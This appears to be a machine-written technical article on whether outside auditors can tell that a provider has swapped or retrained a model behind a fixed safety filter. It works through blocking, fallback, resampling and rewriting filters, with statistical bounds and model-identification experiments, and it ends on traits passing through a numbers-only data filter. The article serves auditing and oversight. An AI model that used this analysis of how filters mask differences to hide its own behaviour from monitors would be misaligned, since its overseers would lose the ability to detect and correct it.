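# Detecting differences between AI models through an output safety filter

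## The auditor's question and the terms it needs

Many companies that offer language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) place a safety filter between the model and the user. The filter reads the model's answer and passes, blocks, changes or replaces it. Users therefore interact with the whole *deployed system*, which consists of the model, its filters, any standing instructions from the provider, and sometimes a backup model. The *underlying model* is the model whose answers enter the filter.

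Suppose a provider sells access to a model under a fixed name and passes its answers through a safety filter. The provider then replaces the model with a cheaper one, or fine-tunes it (trains it further on new examples), without changing the name or the filter. An auditor outside the company can only send prompts and read the filtered answers, which researchers call black-box access. The auditor wants to know whether the filtered answers from before and after the change still differ measurably.

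Both parts of this case occur in practice. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, counted ten documented releases that the Chinese developer DeepSeek offered under the name "deepseek-chat" in its programming interface (API) over nineteen months. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a single filtering system for all the models that its cloud service Azure sells directly, except audio models. A customer who switches between those models without changing the filter settings keeps the same filter.

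Customers ask the question because they want the model they pay for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the reasons a provider might serve something else. A smaller model, or a quantized one (the same model at lower numerical precision), needs less memory and computing power, and a provider under heavy load may send requests to whichever variant is free. Developers who build software on another company's model also worry about changes to it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers change model weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the model's address, and proposes automatic checks that hold back an update until it meets set standards.

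Safety evaluators have a different reason. If a new model gives harmful answers more often and the filter catches every one, users see the same safe service as before, but the service's safety now depends on the filter alone. Microsoft says that when Azure's filtering system is down or too slow, the request still completes and the answer goes out unfiltered.

### Answers as a probability distribution

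A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities that it recomputes at each step. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers. The probability distribution over all possible answers y, written P(y|x), characterises the model on a prompt x. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) includes the sampling settings in this definition, such as temperature, which controls how random the draws are. Under that definition, a provider that changes only the temperature has changed the distribution.

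*Behavioural divergence* is a difference between two models' distributions over answers to the same prompts. A single pair of differing answers is weak evidence of it, since one model will often answer the same prompt differently, so the auditor has to compare many answers from each model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when the researchers asked again.

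### What different filters hide

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) writes the filter as a function G. Given a prompt x, the model draws an answer y from P(y|x), and the user receives y′ = G(y). A *fixed filter* applies the same G, with the same rules and settings, to both models' answers. What the auditor can still learn depends on what G does to the answers it flags.

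In the simplest filters, a classifier gives each answer y a risk score S(y), and the filter blocks the answer, returning nothing, if the score is above a threshold τ. On Azure, a blocked answer is marked "content_filter" and usually has no text. If the service streams the answer, the user keeps the pieces that arrived before the block. The auditor loses the wording of blocked answers but can still count them. The share of answers that are blocked, the *block rate*, is evidence about the underlying model, because a model that writes high-scoring answers more often will have more of them blocked.

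Some filters rewrite answers instead of blocking them. For example, a filter may delete personal data and pass the rest, or use another model to rephrase risky passages. Every prompt then gets an answer, so the auditor has no block rate to measure. Rewriting may also remove differences in wording between the models along with the flagged content, and the auditor often cannot tell which answers the filter has altered.

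A resampling filter discards a flagged answer and has the model try again until an answer passes. If a(x) is the probability that an answer to prompt x passes, the user sees each permitted answer y with probability P(y|x)/a(x). Resampling hides the block rate unless the provider discloses the number of attempts. But it preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted answers, so two models that phrase their harmless answers differently remain distinguishable.

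The last kind replaces the answer with one from a *fallback model*. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for users of its Claude models, gives an example. When a classifier flags a risky cybersecurity request, the service re-runs it on the older Opus 4.8, shows a notice and labels the response with the name of the model that answered. An auditor who has the label can set those answers aside. Without the label, the sample mixes answers from two models, and any two underlying models that share a fallback will look identical on the answers the fallback supplies. One deployed system may combine several treatments. Anthropic's blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, with no fallback, and its API returns only a stop reason for a flagged request unless the customer has set up a fallback.

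All of these differ from a classifier that acts on the prompt before the model answers. That classifier has no answer to judge, so it gives the same result for a single prompt whichever model is in use, and a block carries no information about the model. Azure reports the two kinds of block differently. A flagged prompt produces an error (HTTP 400), while a flagged answer produces a normal response with the "content_filter" marker. An auditor should count them separately where the service allows it. The distinction is less clear in a long conversation, because the classifier also reads the model's earlier answers. It is also unclear in some products. Anthropic says its checks run on each request and on everything the model reads, but its billing rules also cover blocks that come after the model has started to respond.

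### Four cases

Since either the model or the filter may have changed between two rounds of measurement, the auditor may face any of four situations.

| | Same filter | Different filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Same underlying model** | Nothing has changed. Any measured difference comes from chance or from the serving equipment. | Answers may differ although the model is the same. A confounder. |
| **Different underlying model** | The main question: does the difference between the models survive the filter? | Two changes mix in one measurement. The filter change may hide the model change or exaggerate it. Also a confounder. |

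The top-left case is the baseline. Two copies of one model can give somewhat different results because of hardware, software or batching (processing several users' requests together). The difference between such copies is the *noise floor*, and a difference between two models has to exceed it to be detectable.

In practice, the filter can differ while the model stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall note that Azure applies content filtering by default to the same GPT-5 models that OpenAI serves through its own API without that filter. Filters also change over time. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic updated the biology classifier for its Claude Fable models on August 6, 2026, first on its own platforms, with other cloud services to follow.

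The auditor may not know from outside which case applies. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, found that behaviour through the same API had changed dramatically between mid-August and early October. New weights, a new filter or a new rule for routing conversations between models could each produce such a change.

More samples will not necessarily show whether the model or the filter changed. Camargo (2026) proves in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that a hidden layer can turn a model's distribution P into any other distribution Q that uses only outputs P can also produce. The layer does this by multiplying the probability of each output w by Q(w)/P(w). Users then receive exactly the same distribution of outputs as they would from a model with distribution Q and no hidden layer. The proof concerns layers that adjust probabilities before the model draws a token, which are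 more flexible than most output filters, but the same problem applies to them. An auditor needs further evidence that the filter stayed fixed before attributing a difference in outputs to a change of model.

### Measuring a difference

Statisticians have several measures of how far apart two distributions are. For distributions P and Q over the answers to one prompt, with each sum running over all possible answers y:

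- Total variation distance: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)]
- Squared Hellinger distance: H²(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))²

Total variation runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answer in common). It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, such as "the answer contains working code". KL divergence measures how much evidence an answer drawn from P gives, on average, that it came from P rather than Q. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if P can produce an answer that Q never does. The squared Hellinger distance, H², also runs from 0 to 1. It is useful for planning an audit because an auditor who knew both distributions would need a number of answers roughly proportional to 1/H² to tell them apart.

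Suppose a prompt has only two possible outcomes, an acceptable answer and a harmful one, and the old model gives the harmful answer 10% of the time and the new model 20%. Then TV = 0.1, KL(old‖new) ≈ 0.037 with natural logarithms, and H² ≈ 0.010. Someone who sees a single answer and has to guess which model wrote it, with each equally likely beforehand, can be right at most 55% of the time. If instead the old model never gives the harmful answer and the new model gives it 10% of the time, TV is still 0.1, but H² rises to about 0.051. The auditor then needs only about a fifth as many answers, because a single harmful answer shows that the new model wrote it.

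In the first pair of models, the effect on TV depends on the kind of filter. If the filter blocks every harmful answer, the auditor sees block notices 10% of the time from one model and 20% from the other, so TV stays at 0.1. If it resamples instead, both models return the acceptable answer every time and TV falls to zero. By the data processing inequality, no fixed filter can raise TV above 0.1. Real answers vary in wording and content, so a resampling filter will usually leave TV above zero.

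### Testing for a difference

The auditor has only samples from P and Q, and these will differ somewhat by chance even if P and Q are the same. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a *two-sample test*, a statistical test of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The *null hypothesis* is that they do. The auditor measures the difference between the two sets, then computes the *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. One way to compute it is to pool all the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two new sets, and count how often the new sets differ by at least as much as the originals. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is small, by convention often below 0.05.

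Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, set out two rates for judging an audit of this form. The *false-positive rate* is the probability that the test reports a difference when there is none. *Power* is the probability that it reports a difference when there is one. Power depends on the size of the difference, so a power figure means little unless the auditor states that size. For the models with harmful-answer rates of 10% and 20%, behind a filter that blocks harmful answers, a standard comparison of block rates at the 5% significance level has power of about 80% with 200 answers from each model, but below 30% with 50 from each.

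Gao and colleagues take the second set of samples either from published model weights, which the auditor runs independently, or from the same API at an earlier date. An auditor who runs the weights without the provider's filter is comparing unfiltered answers with filtered ones, and may find a difference even if the model is the one advertised. Earlier answers from the same API avoid this problem as long as the filter has not changed since.

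The auditor also has to decide what counts as "the same". *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of providers that secretly answer some requests with another model, notes that honest providers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions. Its null hypothesis therefore covers a set of legitimate configurations, and the study requires a false-positive rate of at most 10% on every honest service it tests.

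When answers pass through a filter, a black-box test can only test the hypothesis that the two distributions of *filtered* answers are equal. Two quite different models can satisfy this hypothesis if the filter removes every difference between their answers. The test also can't establish that the filtered distributions are equal because, as Cen and Alur stress, statistical significance can only be used to reject a null hypothesis, never to confirm one.

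## Working out how much difference a filter can remove

An auditor cannot see what a filter removed, but can often put an upper limit on how much. That limit depends on what the filter does with the answers it flags. The calculations below assume two models with known distributions P and Q over the answers to one prompt. A real auditor knows neither distribution, so the calculations cannot replace a test, but they show which differences a test might find and which no test could.

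### The data processing inequality

A filter can be written as a table of probabilities K(z|y), the probability that the user sees z when the model has written y. For a filter with no randomness, K(z|y) is 1 for a single z and 0 for the rest. If the model's answers have distribution P, the user sees z with probability P′(z) = Σ P(y)K(z|y), summed over all answers y. Q′ is the same thing for the other model. The *data processing inequality* for total variation distance is

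TV(P′, Q′) ≤ TV(P, Q)

and the proof takes three lines:

- TV(P′, Q′) = ½ Σ_z |Σ_y (P(y) − Q(y)) K(z|y)|
- ≤ ½ Σ_z Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)| K(z|y)
- = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)| = TV(P, Q)

The second line holds because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. The third holds because, for each y, the probabilities K(z|y) sum to 1 across all z, since the user always sees something, even if it is only a block notice. Any loss occurs in the second line. If two answers lead to the same z, and P is larger for one while Q is larger for the other, the two differences partly cancel.

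Anyone with the unfiltered answers and a copy of the filter could produce the filtered answers themselves, so no test on filtered answers can beat the best test on unfiltered ones.

*Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (Makur and Zheng, 2015) states the inequality for the f-divergences, a family of measures that includes TV, KL divergence and the squared Hellinger distance H². It also gives the condition under which nothing is lost, which is that the output is a *sufficient statistic*. For a filter without randomness, this means that all the answers leading to one output have the same ratio P(y)/Q(y). A filter preserves H² only under that condition, but it preserves TV whenever P − Q has the same sign for all the answers that share an output. A filter can therefore leave TV unchanged and still make the models harder to tell apart.

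The proof uses the same K for both models, so it applies only to a fixed filter. It also assumes that the filter takes in one model answer for each answer it shows, which is not true of filters that resample.

### What a block notice hides

When a filter replaces every blocked answer with the same notice, the loss in TV has an exact formula, which is derived directly from the definition of TV rather than taken from a published source.

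Let B be the set of answers that the filter blocks. Let a be the total of P(y) − Q(y) over the blocked answers for which P is larger, and b the total of Q(y) − P(y) over the blocked answers for which Q is larger. Before filtering, the answers in B contribute ½(a + b) to TV. After filtering, the user sees only the notice, with probability P(B) from one model and Q(B) from the other. These two block rates differ by a − b, so the contribution falls to ½|a − b|. Permitted answers contribute what they did before. The filter therefore removes

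½(a + b) − ½|a − b| = min(a, b)

Since a cannot exceed P(B) and b cannot exceed Q(B), the loss is at most the smaller of the two block rates. That gives the auditor a bracket for the difference between the underlying models:

TV(P′, Q′) ≤ TV(P, Q) ≤ TV(P′, Q′) + min{P(B), Q(B)}

The auditor can estimate everything on the right from filtered answers. If the filter blocks 1% of each model's answers to a prompt, it hides at most 0.01 of TV on that prompt. The bracket limits how often the models' hidden answers differ, but not how harmful those answers are, because TV gives the same weight to a mild insult and to instructions for making a weapon.

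If the new model writes every kind of blocked answer at least as often as the old one, as with the models whose harmful-answer rates were 10% and 20%, one of a and b is zero and the filter removes no TV. The filter removes TV when each model writes some blocked answers more often than the other, and it removes the most when the two excesses are equal.

Models also refuse requests in their own words. If those refusals look the same as the filter's notice, the auditor has to count them as part of B. Suppose both models give an acceptable answer 90% of the time. In the remaining 10%, the old model writes a harmful answer, which the filter blocks, and the new model declines. If the auditor can tell the notice from the refusal, a = 0.1 and b = 0, and TV stays at 0.1. If they look alike, a and b are both 0.1 and TV falls to zero, so the auditor can't distinguish a model trained to refuse from one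 that relies on the filter. Azure's "content_filter" marker prevents this confusion for customers of its API.

A more detailed notice hides less. If the notice names a category of harm, or the user keeps the text that arrived before the block, the auditor can sort the blocked answers into groups, each with its own a and b. The loss is then the sum of min(a, b) over the groups, which is never more than min(a, b) for the whole set.

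The same arithmetic is a reason to keep prompts separate. If the filter blocks 6% of the old model's answers and 2% of the new model's on one prompt, and the reverse on another, each prompt shows a difference. Adding the counts together gives 4% for both models, which hides the difference.

Some classifiers don't always give the same answer the same score, so a filter may block answer y only with some probability β(y). The formula still holds if each term in a and b is multiplied by β(y). When β is the same for every answer, a and b are both β × TV, and the filter reduces TV to (1 − β) × TV. Such a filter is an *erasure channel* in information theory, which erases each input with the same probability whatever its content. Makur and Zheng note that this channel multiplies every f-divergence by exactly 1 − β.

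### The cost in samples

A filter can reduce TV only slightly and still steeply increase the number of answers needed to tell the models apart. For example, a prompt might have four possible answers, of which the filter blocks the last two.

| Answer | P | Q | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 | Answer 1 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.38 | Answer 2 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Block notice |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Block notice |

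Each answer's probability differs by 0.02 between the models, so TV is 0.04 before filtering. Inside the blocked set, a = b = 0.02, so the filter removes 0.02 of the TV and leaves 0.02. Both models have a block rate of 4%, so counting notices doesn't help tell them apart. The filter halves TV, but it reduces H² from about 0.0056 to about 0.00022, so an auditor needs about 25 times as many answers.

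The reason is that the filter has removed the two answers that best separated the models. H² gives a difference in probability more weight when the answer is rare. When p and q are fairly close, (√p − √q)² is roughly (p − q)² divided by four times their average, so a gap of 0.02 between 0.01 and 0.03 counts far more than the same gap between 0.58 and 0.60. Answer 3 is three times as likely from one model as from the other, so seeing it is good evidence of which model produced it, whereas answer 1 is almost equally likely from both and is hardly evidence at all.

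*Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2023) collects the standard facts that link H² to sample size. The quantity 1 − H², called the Hellinger affinity, multiplies across independent answers, so for n answers it is (1 − H²)ⁿ. The best test can mistake either model for the other, and the sum of these two error probabilities is at most the affinity for n answers. In the example, about 410 unfiltered answers, or about 10,500 filtered ones, are enough to bring the sum down to 10%. These figures apply to an auditor who already knows P and Q. The paper also gives a lower bound on the number of answers needed, which is a constant times 1/H².

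The block rate alone would not have predicted this increase in the number of samples needed. A filter that dropped 4% of answers at random would raise the number by about 4%. The filter in the example also blocks 4%, but it raises the number 25-fold because it blocks the answers on which the models differ most. This may not be rare in practice, because fine-tuning a model for safety changes its risky answers more than its harmless ones, and a safety filter blocks risky answers.

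With a small change to the example, the filter removes the difference entirely. If Q is 0.60, 0.36, 0.01 and 0.03, the models agree on the permitted answers and differ only on the blocked ones. Without the filter, TV is 0.02 and H² is about 0.0054, almost as large as before. With it, both models give answer 1 60% of the time, answer 2 36% of the time and a notice 4% of the time, so no number of samples can separate them. In general, a block-and-refuse filter makes two models identical on a prompt exactly when they give every permitted answer with the same probability.

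### Fallback answers

A fallback model receives the prompt but not the discarded answer, so its answers come from the same distribution, R, whichever underlying model's answer the filter blocked. If the service labels the fallback's answers, as Anthropic does, the label works like a block notice.

If the fallback is unlabelled, the user sees a permitted answer y with probability P(y) + P(B)R(y). A filter that first issued a notice and then replaced each notice with a draw from R would produce the same result. By the data processing inequality, that extra step cannot increase TV, so an unlabelled fallback cannot leave more TV than a visible notice and can leave much less.

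Suppose the old model gives a full answer 54% of the time, a short answer 36% of the time and a harmful one 10% of the time, while the new model gives them 48%, 32% and 20% of the time. If the filter replaces harmful answers with a visible notice, TV is 0.10, and the auditor can see that the block rate has doubled. If a fallback replaces them instead, with a full answer 60% of the time and a short one 40% of the time, users get a full answer with probability 0.54 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.60 from the old model and 0.48 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.60 from the new one. The two services are then identical, even though the new model is twice as likely to write something harmful.

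The cancellation is complete because the fallback divides its answers between full and short in the same 3:2 ratio as both underlying models do when the filter lets their answers through. An exact match is unlikely for long free text, but a partial match still hides part of the block rate, and a fallback from the same developer may well write much like the model it replaces. If the fallback had a style that neither underlying model ever uses, the auditor could identify its answers as well as if they were labeled.

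### Resampling

A filter that keeps drawing answers until one passes can increase the difference between two models. Suppose the filter blocks 99% of each model's answers, and the models have the same distribution over those blocked answers. In the remaining 1%, the old model always writes u and the new model always writes v. Filtering then raises TV from 0.01 to 1, because users of the old model see only u and users of the new model see only v.

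This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the filter's input is now a whole run of attempts, about 100 on average for each answer shown. The inequality limits TV between visible answers to TV between runs, which is 1 − 0.99ᴺ for runs of N attempts. This limit is 0.63 at 100 attempts and approaches 1 as the run gets longer. Ghazi and Issa (2023), in *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy*, give the same expression, 1 − (1 − η)ᵏ, for the most that TV can reach over k queries when each query alone has TV η. The rule that no fixed filter can raise TV therefore holds only for filters that use one model answer for each answer shown. If the provider stops after five attempts and returns a notice, TV in the example is 0.049.

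Resampling can raise TV to at most TV(P, Q) divided by the larger of the two models' pass rates. To see why, let P have the larger pass rate, s. Resampling divides each permitted P(y) by s and each permitted Q(y) by something no larger than s. Dividing both by s would make the total excess of P over Q across the permitted answers at least as large, and that excess would be at most TV(P, Q)/s. With a pass rate of 96%, TV can grow by about 4% at most. TV can increase greatly only on prompts where the filter blocks nearly everything from both models. On ordinary prompts, the loss of the block rate matters more.

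### Rewriting filters and contraction coefficients

The data processing inequality guarantees that TV(P′, Q′) is at most TV(P, Q) for every fixed filter. Some filters have a tighter upper limit. The *contraction coefficient* η of a filter is the largest fraction of a divergence that can remain after filtering, for any pair of distributions. For total variation, this means TV(P′, Q′) is at most η × TV(P, Q), which is an example of a *strong data processing inequality*. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys results of this kind.

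For TV, the coefficient is named after the mathematician Roland Dobrushin, who found a simple way to compute it. *Dobrushin's coefficient* is the largest TV, over all pairs of answers y and y′, between what the user would see if the model wrote y and what the user would see if it wrote y′. Comparing pairs is enough because P can be turned into Q by moving a total probability of TV(P, Q) from some answers to others. After filtering, each bit of moved probability adds at most its size times the coefficient to the remaining TV.

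By this formula, the coefficient is 1 for most safety filters. If a filter always passes two distinct answers unchanged, the outputs after those two answers have nothing in common, so their TV is 1 and so is the coefficient. This applies to any filter that lets ordinary answers through, whether it blocks the rest, hands them to a fallback or rewrites them. The strong inequality then gives no tighter bound than the basic one. Switching to another f-divergence does not help, since Polyanskiy and Wu report that the coefficient of any nontrivial f-divergence equals 1 exactly when Dobrushin's does. Fixing P, as an auditor with a copy of the old model's weights could, does not help either, because the new model might differ only in the answers that pass.

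A coefficient of 1 means that the filter fully preserves the difference between at least one pair of models, but not necessarily the auditor's pair. In the last version of the four-answer example, the filter had a coefficient of 1 and still removed all of the difference between the two models.

The coefficient falls below 1 only if, for every pair of model answers, the filter could produce some output from either one. In practice, the filter has to rewrite everything with some randomness. Suppose a model writes either a blunt answer or a hedged one, and the filter turns blunt answers into hedged ones with probability r = 0.7 and hedged answers into blunt ones with probability s = 0.1. Users then see a blunt answer 30% of the time when the model wrote a blunt one and 10% of the time when it wrote a hedged one. The coefficient is the difference, 0.2. Makur and Zheng give the general formula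 for two answers, |1 − r − s|. If one model is blunt 60% of the time and the other 40%, users see blunt answers 22% and 18% of the time, so TV falls from 0.2 to 0.04.

H² contracts more strongly. Its coefficient for two answers is 1 − (√(r(1−s)) + √(s(1−r)))², which is about 0.065 here. The filter therefore preserves at most about 6.5% of the squared Hellinger distance between any two models, so 1/H² rises at least 15-fold. Such a bound can help an auditor who knows how a rewriting filter works decide whether an audit is feasible.

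*Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly larger table to illustrate a point about privacy. Read as a filter, the table replaces each of four possible answers with one of four standard phrasings. For each answer it chooses at random among three of the phrasings, and the one it leaves out is different for each answer. Any two answers share two phrasings, each with probability 1/3, so the TV between their outputs is 1/3, which is also the coefficient. In the four-answer example, this filter reduces TV from 0.04 to 0.013 and raises the number of samples needed 55-fold. If all four answers were common, the increase would be only about ninefold, because H² is then roughly proportional to TV squared. Grosse and colleagues derive this kind of scaling, 1/(η² TV²), for tests under a privacy limit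 when every outcome's probability stays above a fixed minimum.

The table below shows the effect of each treatment on the four-answer example. In the fallback row, the fallback writes answer 1 with probability 0.6 and answer 2 with probability 0.4.

| Treatment | TV | H² | Samples needed, relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.040 | 0.0056 | 1 |
| Random removal of 4% of answers | 0.038 | 0.0054 | 1.04 |
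| Resampling | 0.021 | 0.00023 | 24 |
| Block notice | 0.020 | 0.00022 | 25 |
| Unlabelled fallback | 0.020 | 0.00021 | 26 |
| Rewriting into standard phrasings | 0.013 | 0.00010 | 55 |

Resampling, a notice and a fallback perform almost equally because the two models have equal block rates, so there is no difference to hide. If the rates differed, the notice would do better than the other two.

Real answers are much longer than one word, which helps the auditor. Polyanskiy and Wu analyse a string of n binary letters in which noise flips each letter independently with probability δ. The coefficient is |1 − 2δ| for one letter, but for the whole string it approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. Even with heavy noise of δ = 0.4, it rises from 0.2 for one letter to about 0.96 for 101 letters. Because small differences add up, a filter that swaps individual words at random can leave long answers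 easy to tell apart if the models differ throughout the text. If they differ in a single word, only that word's coefficient matters. To remove differences more thoroughly, a filter has to map whole answers onto a few standard forms, as the phrasing filter does.

Makur and Zheng state that the coefficient of two successive steps is at most the product of their separate coefficients, so two independent passes through a filter with coefficient 0.2 leave at most 4% of the original TV. Adding a pass-or-block filter after a rewriting filter doesn't lower the limit further, because the pass-or-block filter's coefficient is 1.

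These methods are hard to apply to a commercial rewriting model because K would have to contain the probability of every rewritten text for every original text, and an auditor with black-box access can see neither the original text nor K.

### When a coarse summary loses little

A filter that merges many answers into one notice gives the auditor a coarse summary of what the model wrote. Working from coarse summaries does not have to require many more samples. Pensia and colleagues study a setting in which each of n users sees one sample from P or Q and sends a central server a message with only D possible values. The server has to decide which distribution the samples came from. The statistician chooses the rule that turns samples into messages. They ask how many more samples the server needs than if it received the samples in full.

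An obvious rule is Scheffé's test, which uses one bit to report whether P gives the sample at least as much probability as Q does. It preserves TV exactly, but in the worst case it can square the number of samples needed (up to a constant factor). Pensia and colleagues show this with a family of cases, one of which has P = (0.01, 0.48, 0.51) and Q = (0, 0.50, 0.50). Here Scheffé's test merges the first answer with the third, and H² falls from about 0.0051 to 0.0002. A different bit, which reports only whether the sample was the first answer, halves TV from 0.02 to 0.01 but keeps H² at about 0.0050. Scheffé's test therefore needs about 25 times as many samples as this second rule, even though an auditor comparing the two by TV alone would choose it.

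Their main result is a *reverse data processing inequality*. For any P and Q, there is a rule that summarizes each sample as one of D values and increases the number of samples needed by at most a factor of order max(1, log n\*/D), where n\* is the number needed without summaries. The rule divides the possible values of the ratio P(y)/Q(y) into bands and reports which band each sample falls in. The proof for D = 2 shows where the logarithm comes from. If answers with ratios of at least 2 or at most ½ contribute a large part of H², a single threshold at 2 or ½ keeps a fixed fraction of it. Otherwise, H² comes mostly from answers with ratios close to 1, which can be sorted into bands that double in distance from 1. Only about log(1/H²) of these bands matter, so some threshold keeps at least about 1/log(1/H²) of H².

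The logarithmic factor is unavoidable for some pairs of distributions. The version of the inequality for Hellinger distance also carries a constant factor of 1,800, so it describes how the number of samples needed grows but is no use for planning an audit. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (Kazemi, Pensia and Jog, 2025) extends the result to cases where one distribution is more likely than the other beforehand. It also shows that letting each rule depend on earlier messages reduces the number of samples by at most a factor of about four.

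A safety filter has no such guarantee. The good rule needs both distributions and groups answers by how strongly they favour one model, whereas a safety filter groups them by how risky they look. Its designers had no reason to consider which two models an auditor might compare. In the four-answer example, answer 3 is three times as likely under P as under Q, and answer 4 is three times as likely under Q as under P. The filter replaces both with a notice that is equally likely under either model. This leaves three possible outputs and keeps about 4% of H². A summary that merged the two harmless answers and kept the two risky ones separate would also have three outputs but would keep about 96%.

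The reverse inequality does apply when auditors reduce each filtered answer to a score or category before testing, as they often do. A good choice of score or category loses at most a logarithmic factor compared with using the filtered answers themselves, but it cannot separate answers that the filter has already merged. Choosing well also requires some knowledge of how the models differ, which an auditor may have to get from a first batch of answers.

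An auditor who wants to know which of M candidate models is behind the filter may need even more samples. If the auditor sees full samples and the candidates differ by at least a fixed distance, the number needed grows at most in proportion to log M. When each sample is reduced to a message with a fixed number of possible values, Pensia and colleagues construct cases in which the number grows in proportion to M, even if the rule for producing messages can adapt to earlier ones. A filter that passes most text unchanged is far less restrictive. But on prompts where it blocks almost every answer, the auditor gets little more than one bit per query, and identifying the model from a long list may then take too many queries to be practical.

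## What controlled experiments show survives filtering and rewriting

Since nobody knows the answer distributions of real models, researchers measure experimentally how much of the difference between models survives filtering and rewriting. They collect answers from several models, process all the answers in the same way, and train a classifier to identify which model produced each one. If the processing had removed every difference, the classifier would do no better than chance on new answers.

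When two models contribute equal numbers of answers, the classifier's accuracy also gives a lower limit on TV. If the classifier is right with probability A, the probability that it gives a particular verdict differs between the two models by 2A − 1, so TV averaged over the prompts is at least 2A − 1. An accuracy of 75% means a TV of at least 0.5. Accuracy gives no upper limit, because a better classifier might find differences that this one missed.

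### Naming the model after its answers are rewritten

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, compared five assistants: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a neural network to identify which assistant wrote an answer, using 10,000 answers from each, and tested it on another 1,000 from each. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

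They then had another model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite the answers, and trained new classifiers on the results. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing and 91.8% after translation into Chinese, but fell to 58.1% when the rewriter summarised each answer in one paragraph. Such a rewriter is a fixed filter that alters every answer, and the classifiers, like an auditor, had access only to the altered text.

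Models differ in both the wording and the layout of their answers. When Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words of each answer, accuracy was still 88.9%. When they kept the headings, lists and bold type but replaced all the text with a placeholder, it was 73.1%. A filter that standardises only the wording or only the layout therefore leaves measurable differences. The first token of an answer was enough for about 50% accuracy, which suggests that partial answers are worth saving when a filter cuts off a streamed response.

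Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, ran a similar experiment on newer models. They gave the same 799 prompts to one model from each of eight families, including DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their classifier was right 81.4% of the time on unprocessed answers, against 12.5% by chance, and 71.9% after a full paraphrase. It chose among eight models instead of the earlier experiment's five, was a simple linear classifier, and had about 640 training answers per model instead of 10,000, so its lower accuracy on unprocessed answers does not show that newer models write more alike.

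Turning text into images can remove far more of the differences between models than paraphrasing does. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had three assistants write captions for the same images. A classifier traced almost every caption to the assistant that wrote it, and paraphrasing did little to hide the source. The researchers then gave the captions to image generators and tried to identify the assistant from the resulting pictures. The best accuracy was 49.9%, where guessing would give 33.3%. The same kind of image classifier reached 76.7% when identifying which collection a photograph came from, so it was not simply too weak, though a stronger one might have found more. The captions differed in level of detail, attention to colour and texture, and descriptions of where objects stood, but the generators did not reliably reproduce these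 differences.

| Processing | Sun and colleagues, 5 models (chance 20%) | Modarres and colleagues, 8 models (chance 12.5%) | Tao and colleagues, 3 models (chance 33.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 81.4% | 99.8% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 71.9% | over 95% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% | – | – |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | – | – |
| Paraphrase, then removal of formatting, capitals, punctuation, and opening and closing words | – | 55.9% | – |
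| Conversion into an image | – | – | 49.9% |

Accuracy falls most when the processing discards content, as in a summary or a picture, and much less when it changes only how the content is expressed. Accuracy is also lower for tasks that fix most of what the answer can contain, such as rewriting a given text or combining given sources. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth. It was right for 95% of answers that gave an argument or advice, but for only 36% of rewrites and 39% of answers that combined sources.

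### Traits that pass through a format filter

Experiments on *subliminal learning* use a filter that leaves nothing in the data a reader would recognise. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is a LoRA Artifact*, have since retested it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct a *teacher* model to love cats, for example, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
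2. A filter discards every completion that has the wrong format or contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researchers fine-tune a *student*, which starts from the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the completions that passed.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings and 100 times each.

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal, although its training data contained only numbers. Nief and colleagues found that training the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way raised the share of answers naming a wolf from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. The share reached 97.9% when they used a different standing instruction during both training and testing. Other preferences, such as one for dolphins, did not transfer.

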